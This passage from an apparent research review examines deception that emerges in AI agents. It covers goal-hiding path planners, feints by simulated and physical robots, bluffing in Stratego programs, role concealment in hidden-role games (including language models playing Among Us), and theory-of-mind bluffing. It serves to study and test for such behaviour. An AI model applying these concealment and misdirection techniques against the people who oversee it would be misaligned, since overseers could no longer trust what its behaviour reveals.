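The most common measure of deception is the probability that a goal-recognition formula assigns to the real goal. It is convenient but somewhat circular, because the agents choose their actions using similar formulas. It can also give a better score to agents that fail. In Lewis and Miller's tests with continuous movement, the older method sometimes seemed more deceptive because its agent never reached the goal.

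Comparing agents at the same percentage of their paths has another problem, since half of a long path gives the observer more time than half of a short one. Lewis and Miller therefore also counted the steps left after the last deceptive point. The older method left significantly more steps, so an observer had longer to act once the goal was clear.

Liu and colleagues also tested 69 people, who saw 25%, 50% or 75% of a path and knew that the agent might be hiding its destination. After 25%, their guesses were close to chance. With three possible goals, people who had seen 75% of the path guessed the ambiguity model's destination slightly more accurately than the honest agent's, though the difference was under 3% and probably noise. The deceptive agents did better with five goals.

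People found even the honest agent deceptive early on, by the score described above, presumably because they expected a trick. A wrong guess is therefore weak evidence that the agent hid anything, and should be compared with guesses about an honest agent on the same map.

Races and captures test whether hiding the goal helps the agent. They matter because an agent can make its real goal seem less likely and still get caught, as Lewis and Miller's pirate shows. That pirate used a fixed formula, whereas Strouse and colleagues' Bob learned from Alice's behaviour. The best of these tests is probably a race against an opponent that has learned, with an honest agent as a control.

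### Goal-hiding without a deception term

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes the closest case to emergent goal-hiding, a game called "physical deception". Cooperating agents can observe which of several landmarks is their target. An adversary also tries to reach the target but can't observe which landmark it is.

*Coding for Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a reward under which the agents score better the closer any one of them is to the target, and worse the closer the adversary is. The reward has no term for what the adversary infers. But the agents can hide which landmark is the target by spreading out to cover all of them. This doesn't lower their score, because among the agents only the one closest to the target counts.

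Hiding the target is only partly emergent here, because the designers reward the agents for keeping the adversary away from it. The game's description explains why spreading out would help, but doesn't show that the agents spread out for that reason. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* compares training methods by how well agents score against adversaries, but a higher score could also come from reaching the target more efficiently. A better control would be an adversary that already knows the target. If the agents still spread out, they are probably not doing it to hide anything.

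The adversary's behaviour also matters. In *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary* (2020), the adversary either learns or follows a fixed rule of heading for whichever landmark has an agent closest to it. Agents could exploit the fixed rule by keeping one agent next to a decoy. That would be falsification, but a learning adversary might stop being fooled by it.

A lone agent cannot cover several landmarks, so hiding its target would usually slow it down. The "keep-away" game in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) is closer to this situation. A single agent knows the target, and an adversary that doesn't know it tries to push the agent away or occupy the target first. This gives the agent a reason to hide where it is going, but the game's rules alone don't show that agents learn to do so.

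Strouse and colleagues' key-and-door game would be a good way to test whether agents learn to hide their goals just by being trained to win. Their control Alice never took the master key, but she had trained alone and so had no reason to hide her goal. They describe a competitive reward that goes only to the first agent to reach the right goal, but they use it to explain what Alice is preparing for and don't train her on it. Researchers could set β to zero and train Alice against Bob with this reward. If she learned to take the master key but stopped taking it when Bob could not see her, she would have learned to hide her goal without being rewarded directly for hiding it.

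## Have game-playing agents learned to feint?

A footballer who leans left and then runs right hides the real direction for only a fraction of a second, but that can be enough to get past a defender. The lean is a feint, which means starting one action so that an opponent responds to it while the agent does another. Researchers have reported feints in simulated kickers, in a program that plays StarCraft II and, most recently, in a humanoid robot. Most of these reports are based on watching the agents play, which is weak evidence because an agent may also swerve to regain its balance or in response to its opponent.

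### Testing for a feint

A convincing case that an agent has learned to feint needs three findings. First, the opponent should respond to the agent's initial movement as it would to the start of a real attack. Second, the agent should do better when the opponent responds than when it doesn't. Third, the movement should stop helping the agent when the opponent can't see it, or disappear if the agent trains only against opponents that can't see it.

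Suppose an attacker always leans to one side, then either attacks on that side or switches to the other. The defender can follow the lean or ignore it. The table gives invented numbers for the attacker's chance of scoring.

| | Defender follows | Defender ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Feint | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Let *q* be the share of leans that the defender follows. The attacker does equally well with real attacks and feints when

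0.4*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*) = 0.7*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

which gives *q* = 8/11, or about 73%. Let *p* be the share of leans that are real. The defender does equally well by following and ignoring when

0.4*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 6/11, or about 55%. At this equilibrium, the attacker scores 54% of the time.

Feints and responses limit each other, as bluffing and trust do in a hybrid equilibrium. Defenders can't ignore leans, because real attacks would then score 90% of the time. If attackers stopped feinting, defenders would follow every lean, and attacks would score only 40% of the time.

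At equilibrium, feints score no more often than real attacks, so equal success rates don't show that feints are useless. The important difference is between a feint's score when the defender follows it (0.7) and when the defender doesn't (0.1).

Blinding the defender can also give a misleading result. A defender that can't see the lean and picks a side at random matches the lean half the time. Real attacks then score 0.65 and feints 0.4, but the attacker's overall score stays at 0.54, because at this mix of leans the defender does equally well whatever it does. Experimenters therefore have to score feints and real attacks separately.

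The frequency of feints also doesn't show how well they work. If defenders recovered better, so that a feint they followed scored 0.5 instead of 0.7, they would follow 89% of leans, and attackers would feint more often, 56% of the time instead of 45%.

### Simulated kickers and wrestlers

In the best-known early report, *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies in contests that included a penalty shoot-out and sumo wrestling. A kicker gained 1,000 points for a goal and lost 1,000 for a failed attempt. The defender's reward was the reverse, plus bonuses for touching the ball and staying on its feet. At first, the agents also earned points at every step for basics such as standing and moving towards the ball, but these points were gradually reduced to zero early in training. None of the rewards was specifically for deception.

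The kicker learned to move quickly left and right near the ball, which Bansal and colleagues describe as fooling the defender. The defender learned to move in response to the kicker, so the first condition is at least plausible. The paper doesn't report whether the kicker scored more often when the defender followed its first movement, or whether it still moved from side to side when the defender couldn't see it. The kicker may have been lining up its shot, especially since the ball's position varied.

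In one sumo run, an agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Stepping aside is a good tactic but a weaker candidate for a feint, because the charging agent responded to where its opponent really was, and the opponent then moved. It would be closer to a feint if the opponent had stood near the edge to invite the charge.

### A humanoid takes penalties

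Much stronger evidence comes from *Dynamics-Induced Commitment in Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which a humanoid learned to shoot at a goal 7.5 metres away and a four-legged robot learned to save. The keeper gained 5 points for a save and lost 5 for a goal, and the shooter's reward was the reverse. Neither robot was rewarded for changing direction, predicting its opponent or deceiving it. The humanoid's kick came from recordings of an ordinary human kick, so it is unlikely to have copied a feint.

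In one sequence, the humanoid changes the direction of its shot just before touching the ball, the keeper moves to the wrong place, and the shot goes in. Geng and colleagues show this in simulation and with physical robots, though they give no success rate for the physical ones.

They also measured how late the humanoid could switch sides. Starting from stored moments in the run-up, they told it to switch and recorded where the ball went. Switching worked 95% of the time when the humanoid was 0.8 metres from the ball, but only 2% of the time at 0.5 metres. They put the point of no return at about 0.29 seconds before contact. But the side was predictable with about 92% accuracy half a second before contact. So for roughly 0.2 seconds, the humanoid can still switch away from the side its movements indicate.

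A feint in that window can work. Against a scripted feint, keepers that waited saved 74% of shots, while keepers that acted on their early prediction saved 50%. But when the ball's launch speed rose by a quarter, the keeper's spare time fell from 0.13 seconds to 0.005, and its save rate after waiting fell from 74% to 47%. Feints exploit this time pressure, because a defender that could always wait until it was sure would never need to respond to a lean.

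Rewarding a shooter only for goals can favour misleading movements. If the keeper saves equally well on both sides, the shooter gains nothing by aiming more shots at one side, but it can score more by making the keeper's predictions less accurate. Geng and colleagues derive this formally, and the keeper's measured performance on the two sides was similar enough to be consistent with their derivation.

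It is less clear how often the shooter learned to exploit this. Between the two training runs analysed, which used different ball speeds, the shooter's changes of target rose from 4.7 to 28.9 per episode. But these are changes in a command, and the body doesn't always follow. The shots also went to the same side 85% of the time in one run and 92% in the other, so a keeper could usually have guessed the side without watching the run-up. In the sample used for the equilibrium analysis, the keeper committed to the correct side 21 times and to the wrong side three times, and it saved two of the three shots where it chose wrongly.

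A comparison of keepers against the same learned shooter is also hard to interpret:

| Keeper | Read the shot correctly | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on its first prediction | 37% | 24.0% |
| Can wait | 73% | 24.6% |
| Has a retrained predictor | 72% | 47.2% |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing between two sides, which would suggest that the shooter was sending the first keeper the wrong way. But the figure probably includes other failures too, because the retrained predictor's overall accuracy was 72%, lower than its accuracy for either side (86% and 91%).

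The keeper that could wait presumably identified the ball's side too late to reach the ball. Retraining the predictor helped much more than letting the keeper wait. The original predictor had stayed frozen while the shooter learned, so the shooter may have found movements that confused only that network. In every episode sampled, the keeper with the retrained predictor settled on a side only after the ball's side had become fixed, so a late switch could not fool it.

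The shooter's behaviour is probably emergent feinting on at least some kicks, but there is little evidence that it relies on feinting. A direct test would be to hide the humanoid's body from the keeper while leaving the ball visible. If the shooter does rely on feinting, shots that switched sides should then lose most of their advantage over shots that didn't.

### Boxing, football and table tennis

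Other recent robots have learned competitive tactics that fall short of feints. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained humanoids to box by self-play and ran the result on two physical robots. They looked for manoeuvres such as counters and slips, in which a boxer moves out of the path of a punch. In an earlier version of the study, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026) claimed that "slip-and-counter tactics" had emerged. A boxer can slip a real punch without suggesting anything false.

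Their main measure of attacking skill would also count a fake punch as a failure. The measure is the share of attempted punches that land with enough force, and the best agent scored 69% against a simpler self-play opponent. An agent that threw one punch to draw the guard and landed the next would score 50%.

Even a clear feint would be hard to interpret here, because the robots learned their movements from recordings of professional boxers. Feints by older simulated fighters would be hard to interpret for the same reason. In 2021, Jungdam Won and colleagues trained simulated boxers and fencers from human recordings. *MAAIP* (2023) reports dodging, blocking and finding openings in agents trained to imitate fighting demonstrations, and *Neural Categorical Priors for Physics-Based Character Control* (2023) describes boxers that defended and dodged like professionals. Researchers would need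 to check whether such an agent feints more against opponents that respond, or just replays a sequence a human once performed.

*Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) describes a game between four-legged robots, with two attackers and one defender, in which an attacker waits and draws the defender closer. The wait may be a lure, but the attacker might also have been waiting for its team-mate to get into position. Comparing how long it waits when the defender can and can't move would help to separate the two explanations.

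Some agents' designs give them little opportunity to feint. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to choose where to place its shots in table tennis. With the same motor skills on both sides, the learned strategy won 73% of points against one that always aimed away from the opponent, and 89% against one that always aimed for the centre. But the robot keeps the same target throughout each stroke, so it can't start one shot and switch to another. Its opponent's strategy receives the positions of the ball and both players but no information about the racket, so it couldn't respond to a fake swing anyway.

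### Did AlphaStar feint?

In StarCraft II, players command armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. A 2024 survey of AI deception by Peter Park and colleagues says that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, learned to send forces to one area as a distraction and attack elsewhere once its opponent had moved. The survey attributes this to gameplay data but cites a 2019 article from the news site Vox, not an analysis of replays. DeepMind's main paper on AlphaStar, published in *Nature* in 2019, concentrates on how well the program played and doesn't test whether it feinted.

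The claim is plausible, since diversions are a normal part of StarCraft II. But AlphaStar learned by imitating human games before it improved through self-play, so it may have copied diversions rather than discovered them. A split attack also may not be a feint. If the first force does real damage when the opponent ignores it, the attacker is fighting on two fronts.

Replays could show whether opponents moved their armies in response to a diversion and whether AlphaStar then attacked the place they had left. An experimenter could also restart a game just before the diversion and hide the diversionary force from the opponent. If the main attack then did much worse, the diversion had probably worked by drawing defenders away.

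### Feints supplied by the designer

Researchers can build feints into agents instead of relying on them to emerge. In *Feint Behaviors and Strategies*, Liu and Peng generate feints from palindrome-based templates, in which a movement goes partway into an attack and then returns along much the same path. Their method links each fake movement to a follow-up action and accounts for the time and space the feint gains, including its effects in games with more than two players.

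This is specified deception, because the agents learn when to use a feint but don't have to discover that such a movement exists or that its effects on an opponent are worth considering. Liu and Peng report large gains in reward and more varied games. The gains are evidence that feints are useful in these games, though some could come from having a larger set of movements. A control group with equally many extra movements that don't resemble attacks would help rule this out.

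### When the opponent simply breaks

In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues used the same simulated bodies as Bansal and colleagues. They froze the policies of trained agents and used reinforcement learning to find opponents that beat them. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The new blocker fell into a heap on the ground without touching the runner, and the runner often fell over too.

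Gleave and colleagues also ran a blinding test, which is missing from the reports of feints. When the runner could not see the blocker's movements, it beat the fallen blocker almost every time, although blinding made it worse against ordinary blockers. The fallen blocker had therefore benefited from how the runner reacted to seeing its posture.

But this isn't a feint, because the runner didn't respond as it would to the start of a real block. The definition in *AI Deception* requires the receiver to respond rationally to what it believes, at least within the limits of its abilities. It is hard to think of any belief about the blocker that would make falling over sensible. The unfamiliar posture seems to have disrupted the runner's network, much as the messages in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* disrupted learning.

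Attacks on Go programs are closer to deception. In 2023, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that normally plays far better than any human, even though amateurs could beat the adversary. Its most effective strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high until shortly before the capture.

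Unlike the runner's fall, KataGo's moves elsewhere would have been reasonable if the ring had been safe. The adversary benefited from this mistake, and training had selected the adversary's moves because they caused it. That is enough to count as deception under the working definition used here.

The main argument against calling the attack on KataGo deception is that nothing was hidden, since both players can see every stone. The adversary set up a position that KataGo evaluated wrongly, and it didn't need to imitate the start of another plan to do so. But a predator can also overlook camouflaged prey when light from the prey reaches its eyes. The attack therefore seems to mislead KataGo about the position, even though it isn't a feint.

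Further training can help distinguish feints from this kind of error. Gleave and colleagues found that a runner retrained against one adversary learned to resist it, but they could then find another that worked. Newly trained adversaries also beat Go programs that had later been improved to resist attack. A defender can learn to resist each of these tricks without losing anything, because a runner gives up nothing by staying upright when a blocker lies down. By contrast, a defender that trains against feints should still follow some leans, because ignoring all of them would let real attacks through.

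## How do agents learn to conceal pieces and roles?

In the board game Stratego, a player may try to hide a piece's rank for hundreds of moves, whereas a feint hides an agent's next action only for a moment. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a Flag that the opponent tries to capture. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see the two ranks, and the weaker piece leaves the board.

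In Stratego, unlike chess, a move's value depends partly on what the opponent infers from it about hidden pieces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player's hidden 9, worth 20 points, can capture a 6 worth 4 points. The capture would reveal the 9's rank, raising the chance that the opponent's 10 catches it from 10% to 40%. Capturing the 6 gains 4 points but raises the expected loss by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, so the player does better to leave the 6 alone.

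A move reveals nothing about a piece if the player would make it equally often with any piece. Suppose an unknown piece is equally likely to be a 10 or a Scout (rank 2). If the player chases enemy pieces only with a 10, a chase shows that the piece is a 10. If the player chases 60% of the time with a 10 and 30% of the time with a Scout, a chase raises the probability of a 10 from 50% to only 67%. Moving every piece alike would waste the strong pieces, so a good strategy reveals some information but randomizes moves to limit how much.

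### DeepNash

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned Stratego entirely by self-play. It was rewarded only for the result of each game, so any concealment it learned emerged from learning to win.

Self-play tends to go round in circles in games like this, with bluffing and trust rising and falling in turn as they can around a hybrid equilibrium. DeepNash dampens these cycles by comparing its current policy π with a fixed reference policy. Whenever it takes an action *a* during training, its reward falls by

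η · ln(π(*a*) / π_ref(*a*))

and its opponent's rises by the same amount. With η = 0.2, an action that DeepNash takes 40% of the time and the reference takes 10% of the time reduces the reward by 0.2 × ln 4, or about 0.28. This pulls the policy towards the reference until learning settles down. The settled policy then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In simple two-player games, the sequence provably converges to an equilibrium. In Stratego, DeepNash can only approximate one.

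DeepNash's network receives the last 40 moves and a list of the ranks that each piece could still have, given what both players have seen. The list includes DeepNash's own pieces, so the designers gave the network information about which ranks an opponent could have ruled out for them. DeepNash does not search ahead or estimate which pieces its opponent probably has.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate DeepNash's play with games against people. In one game, which it won, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8 but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. Its opponent's 10 and 9 had been revealed, while none of DeepNash's remaining pieces had been and only two had moved. In another game, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave that move zero probability. Perolat and colleagues suggest that it was protecting the 9's identity, which is plausible but untested. One could easily test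 this by marking the 9 as already revealed in the network's input and seeing whether DeepNash then takes the 6.

They also show DeepNash passing off weak pieces as strong and strong pieces as weak. In one game, it chased an 8 with a Scout, as if the Scout were a 10. The opponent brought up its Spy, a weak piece that can capture a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy to the Scout. In another game, DeepNash's piece was the 10, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. Each kind of bluff makes the other more effective.

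Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" as a human observer naturally might. The examples fit the working definition of deception reasonably well, since the opponents responded as if the piece had a different rank and lost material as a result. But these examples were selected, so they don't show how often DeepNash bluffs or how much bluffing contributes to its results.

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier programs. It also won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, which placed it third in the site's rankings.

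### Beating the best human player

DeepNash was still weaker than the best people. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that most strong players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there, and that its opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

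Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, has since surpassed human players. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost at least $3 million.

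Ataraxos also learns by self-play, with one network for arranging the pieces and another for moving them. Unlike DeepNash, it searches during the game. A third network, trained on self-play games, estimates which arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces are likely. Ataraxos samples arrangements from it, plays out each candidate move for 40 turns and averages the estimated results. It then raises the probabilities of the better moves and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

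The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, mostly measure how well Ataraxos infers its opponent's hidden pieces. The move network is rated 2095 without search and 2218 with it, on a scale where a 120-point lead means scoring about two thirds of the available points. The rating with search drops to 2148 if the search assumes that the opponent has been moving at random. Better guesses about hidden pieces therefore probably help, though the uncertainty ranges for 2218 and 2148 overlap slightly.

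Unpredictability helped during training as well. Ataraxos's training objective includes terms that favour random behaviour, and these terms weaken as training proceeds. When Sokota and colleagues weakened them too quickly, the program improved fast but became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. Its concealment therefore comes from both the reward for winning and the designers' push towards varied play.

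People who played Ataraxos found its pieces harder to identify from their movements than human players' pieces. They also said it used some common bluffs sparingly but tried others that people consider far too risky. These are only impressions, but researchers could measure how identifiable Ataraxos's pieces are by training one network to identify hidden pieces in its games and another to do so in games between experts, then comparing the networks' accuracy.

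### Passing as an ally

In hidden-role games, players conceal which side they are on. *The Resistance: Avalon* has three Resistance members, one of whom is called Merlin, and two spies. Only Merlin and the spies know who the spies are. Players propose teams for missions and vote on them publicly. Each member of an approved team then secretly chooses whether the mission succeeds or fails. Only spies may choose failure, and the mission fails if any of them does. The Resistance wins after three successful missions, and the spies win after three failed ones.

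Spies win by sabotaging missions, but sabotage also exposes them. If a two-person mission fails, an innocent member knows that the other is a spy, so a spy may do better to let an early mission succeed. Merlin also has to conceal his role, because if the Resistance would otherwise win, one of the spies gets to guess who Merlin is, and the spies win if the guess is correct.

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built DeepRole, a program that plays Avalon (*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, 2019). Its calculations reward only winning, with no separate reward for being misidentified. It cannot read or write chat messages, so it hides its role only through its proposals, votes and actions on missions.

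DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible role assignments. After each public event, it updates these according to how likely each player would have been to act that way in each role, and rules out assignments that contradict the events. It plans by simulating the next part of the game many times, making actions more probable if they would have done better than its current strategy. Neural networks use the updated role probabilities to estimate who will win from the positions these simulations reach. A vote that gives away a spy therefore lowers the spies' estimated chance of winning.

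Serrino and colleagues tested it in online games with people. The table shows how often the fifth player won, depending on who the other four were.

| Other four players | Fifth player | Won overall | Won as a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | DeepRole | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| DeepRole | Human | 38.8% | 57.8% |
| Human | DeepRole | 60.0% | 67.4% |
| Human | Human | 48.1% | 59.7% |

DeepRole did better than people overall, but there is only weak evidence that it is better at passing as an ally among people. It played as a spy with four humans just 43 times, and its advantage of 7.7 percentage points is about the size of the standard error.

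The ablations show that DeepRole plays worse without its logical deductions and the part of its network that estimates each side's chance of winning. Both parts help every role, so the ablations provide little evidence about concealment.

The best example of concealment comes from a human player's commentary on one game. DeepRole, playing as Merlin, voted against missions that it knew contained no spies, which made it look as if it didn't know who the spies were. The Resistance won anyway. In another game, a human Merlin kept proposing missions without spies, and DeepRole correctly guessed who Merlin was. Voting against a safe mission looks like a mistake unless one considers what voting for it would reveal. To test whether this explains DeepRole's votes, researchers could remove the spies' final guess at Merlin's identity from the rules, retrain the program and see whether Merlin still votes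 against safe missions.

### Paying an agent to change beliefs

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, rewarded deception directly. In their game, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier harvests trees. Only the red soldier can see which team the others belong to. The soldiers can move and shoot but not talk, so they can hide their roles only through behaviour.

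Red's bonus for an action is −ln ρ, where

ρ = π_true(*a*) / Σ_z π_z(*a*) · P(*z*)

The numerator is the probability that a player in red's true role would take the action. The denominator is the overall probability of the action according to the observer, given the probability P(*z*) that it assigns to each role *z*. An observer that reasons by Bayes' rule multiplies its belief in the true role by ρ.

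Suppose a blue soldier thinks another player has a 20% chance of being red, 20% green and 60% blue. Red would take a particular action 10% of the time, green 50% and blue 30%. The denominator is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.30, so ρ is one third. After seeing the action, the soldier lowers the probability that the player is red from 20% to 6.7%, and red earns a bonus of ln 3, or about 1.1. If the soldier is already certain that the player is red, ρ is 1 and red earns no bonus for pretending.

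Red can't observe what blue believes, so a separate network learns to predict how others will interpret red's actions. This network is used only during training, to calculate the bonus.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus and four without. On average, blue players assigned a probability of 0.71 to other players' true roles when red received no bonus and 0.62 when it did. Guessing from the number of players on each team would give 0.66, so Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. That would meet Mitri's strict definition of deception, but the data are too noisy to establish it, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages overlap and both include 0.66.

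Red's average score improved from −8.7 to −7.2, on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is +10. Red still lost most of its games, so confusing blue about roles did not help it much.

Red did not learn to deceive in the groups without the bonus, which serve as the ablation. Either deception is not very useful to red in this game, or it is too hard to discover by trial and error. Green did become increasingly deceptive, although it never received a bonus and its goals did not conflict with blue's. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red learned to imitate green, which made blue hostile to green players, so green had to hide its role to survive. If so, green should become less deceptive when red has no bonus and doesn't imitate green.

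### When detection decides whether hiding pays

In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a game inspired by *Among Us*. Four Crewmates collect fuel for their ship, while one Impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. The players vote on whom to send to jail when an active Crewmate outside the beam's range sees someone being frozen, or after 200 steps without a vote. They can send explicit messages only through their votes.

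Each agent gained 4 points if its team won and lost 4 points if its team was defeated. Smaller rewards encouraged Crewmates to handle fuel and the Impostor to freeze them, but no reward depended on whether anyone identified the Impostor. In some training runs, the Impostor learned to freeze only isolated Crewmates, and Crewmates learned to move in pairs. The Impostor's choice looks like concealment, because a witness triggers a vote, but isolated Crewmates may also be easier targets. Turning off voting would show whether the Impostor still preferred them.

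Ten training runs with the same rules ended in three different ways. In five runs, the Impostor usually won by freezing Crewmates. In three, Crewmates won by voting out the Impostor, and in the other two they won mainly by delivering fuel. Kopparapu and colleagues call these outcomes equilibria, though not in the game-theoretic sense. One side became so effective that the other rarely had experiences that would have taught it a better response.

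In the runs that Crewmates came to win, their networks learned to identify the Impostor sooner. Two training aids used the players' true roles. One helped the networks estimate how good a situation was, and the other trained them to predict who the Impostor was. When Kopparapu and colleagues removed both aids, the Impostor came to dominate in all ten runs by freezing Crewmates. An Impostor has little reason to hide from Crewmates that can't recognise one, so a lack of concealment may reflect poor detection by its opponents as much as the Impostor's own limitations. The same could be true of Aitchison's red soldier.

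### Hiding roles in conversation

People who play these games argue, accuse and make excuses, which none of these agents could do. Language models can, but most studies prompt existing models without training them on the game. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us* this way. Their models mostly gave vague answers and rarely told outright lies, and deception was not reliably linked to winning. Because the models were not trained on the outcomes of their games, the study measured their existing behaviour rather than what they would learn by playing.

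Sarkar and colleagues (2025) did train language models on a similar game, in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Besides rewarding wins, they trained crewmates to work out from the discussion who the impostor was. They also rewarded crewmates for messages that moved other crewmates' beliefs towards the right answer. The models learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence, and crewmates won about twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

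Like Aitchison and colleagues, they rewarded agents for changing others' beliefs, but crewmates earned the reward by making those beliefs more accurate. The higher win rate is therefore evidence that models can learn to expose an impostor through conversation, but it doesn't show how well an impostor can learn to talk its way out of suspicion. Testing that would require measuring how much the impostor's own messages lower the crewmates' suspicion, and whether this effect grows when the impostor is trained only to win.

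## What does a model of another's beliefs add?

DeepNash chased an 8 with a Scout because moves like that had won games in training. A player could also find this bluff by working out what the opponent will infer from the chase. That takes a theory of mind, an explicit model of what another agent believes, wants or will infer. Some of the agents described so far have part of one. Path planners calculate an observer's guesses from a formula, and DeepRole estimates how its votes will look to the other players. A deeper theory of mind also accounts for opponents that expect to be misled.

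### Levels of theory of mind

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated a buyer and a seller who meet only once. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and takes it for free, but loses a point for each step. The seller sees the choice and knows both distances, but not how much the buyer values each fruit. It then sets a price for each, and the buyer buys one. The two fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices.

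Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and the orange is 8, and the buyer values the apple at 1 and the orange at 9. The simulated buyers chose partly at random, but this example leaves that out.

- A buyer with no model of the seller (level −1) takes the orange, because 9 − 8 = 1 is better than 1 − 2 = −1.
- A level-0 seller reacts to this behaviour. It infers that the orange must be worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under 8 for it. The buyer pays, gains about 1 more point and ends up with about 2.
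- A level-1 buyer predicts how the seller will interpret its choice. It takes the apple and loses 1 point. The seller infers only that the apple is worth at least 2, and does best to charge about 5 for each fruit. The buyer then buys the orange, gains 4 points and ends up with 3.
- A level-2 seller expects this trick. It knows that almost any buyer would take the nearer fruit here, so it learns almost nothing from the choice.

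Alon and colleagues rewarded the buyer only for fruit and money saved. Strouse and colleagues had penalised their agent Alice for how much her actions revealed about her goal, but Alon and colleagues used that quantity only to measure the result. The level-1 buyer's choices revealed much less about its preferences than the level −1 buyer's did, especially when one fruit was close.

In an earlier workshop version, *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* (Schulz, Alon and colleagues, 2023), the deception is emergent, but the designers gave the level-1 buyer an accurate model of the level-0 seller. The simulation therefore doesn't show how an agent would acquire such a model. Alon and colleagues also stress that theory of mind produced deception only when combined with a conflict of interest.

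### What scepticism can and can't do

The level-2 seller ignores the choice of a nearby fruit, but treats the choice of a distant one as stronger evidence of the buyer's preference than a level-0 seller would. Only a buyer that strongly prefers oranges would walk 8 steps for one when it could have bluffed.

Scepticism keeps the seller from forming a false belief, but the seller still doesn't learn what the buyer wants. In the example, the seller still charges about 5 for each fruit after the buyer takes the apple, so the bluff works. Taking the apple counts as falsification when the seller is level-0 and as concealment when it is level-2.

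A level-3 buyer, which anticipates the scepticism, can therefore do little better than repeat the level-1 buyer's choices. The number of planning problems an agent has to solve also grows exponentially with its level. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average.

Modelling another agent too deeply can also hurt the modeller. Each agent assumes that the other is exactly one level below it. Suppose a level-2 seller meets a level −1 buyer that values the orange at 8.5 and honestly walks 8 steps to get it. The seller assumes the buyer is level 1. By the example's arithmetic, a level-1 buyer would take the orange only if it were worth more than 9.5, so the seller charges 9.5 for the orange and 0.5 for the apple. The buyer buys the apple, and the seller gets 0.5, whereas a level-0 seller would have got almost 8.

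The follow-up paper *Between prudence and paranoia* (2023) pairs agents that reason deeply with partners that play at random in a repeated ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues show that overly cautious agents wrongly come to believe that their partner is trying to trick them, and so lose rewards. They suggest that paranoia in people may involve too much strategic reasoning about others rather than too little.

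### Deceivers in a population

Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, let agents copy strategies that earned others more. They used a public-goods game in which the good is shared knowledge. Each contributor pays *c*, and every participant then receives

*r* · *c* · (number of contributors) / (number of participants)

With five participants, *c* = 1 and *r* = 3, each gains 2 if all contribute. If one contributes nothing, it gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4 each.

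Cooperators contribute and pay a tax that supports punishers, who fine open defectors. A deceiver contributes nothing but looks like a cooperator, so punishers leave it alone and only an "interrogator" can catch it. Deceiving lowers an agent's payoff by an amount that depends on the mental effort, the risk of giving itself away and its skill at communicating. Agents can also stay out of the game for a fixed payoff, and they occasionally switch strategy at random.

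Under these payoffs, deceivers should spread when they outscore both cooperators and open defectors. Everyone in a game receives the same share, so a deceiver outscores a cooperator if deceiving costs less on average than the contribution and the tax together, and outscores an open defector if it costs less than the fine. Raising the fine for open defection alone therefore makes deception more attractive by comparison. Sarkadi and colleagues found that cooperation could recover when institutions investigated and punished both defection and deception, case by case and without central control.

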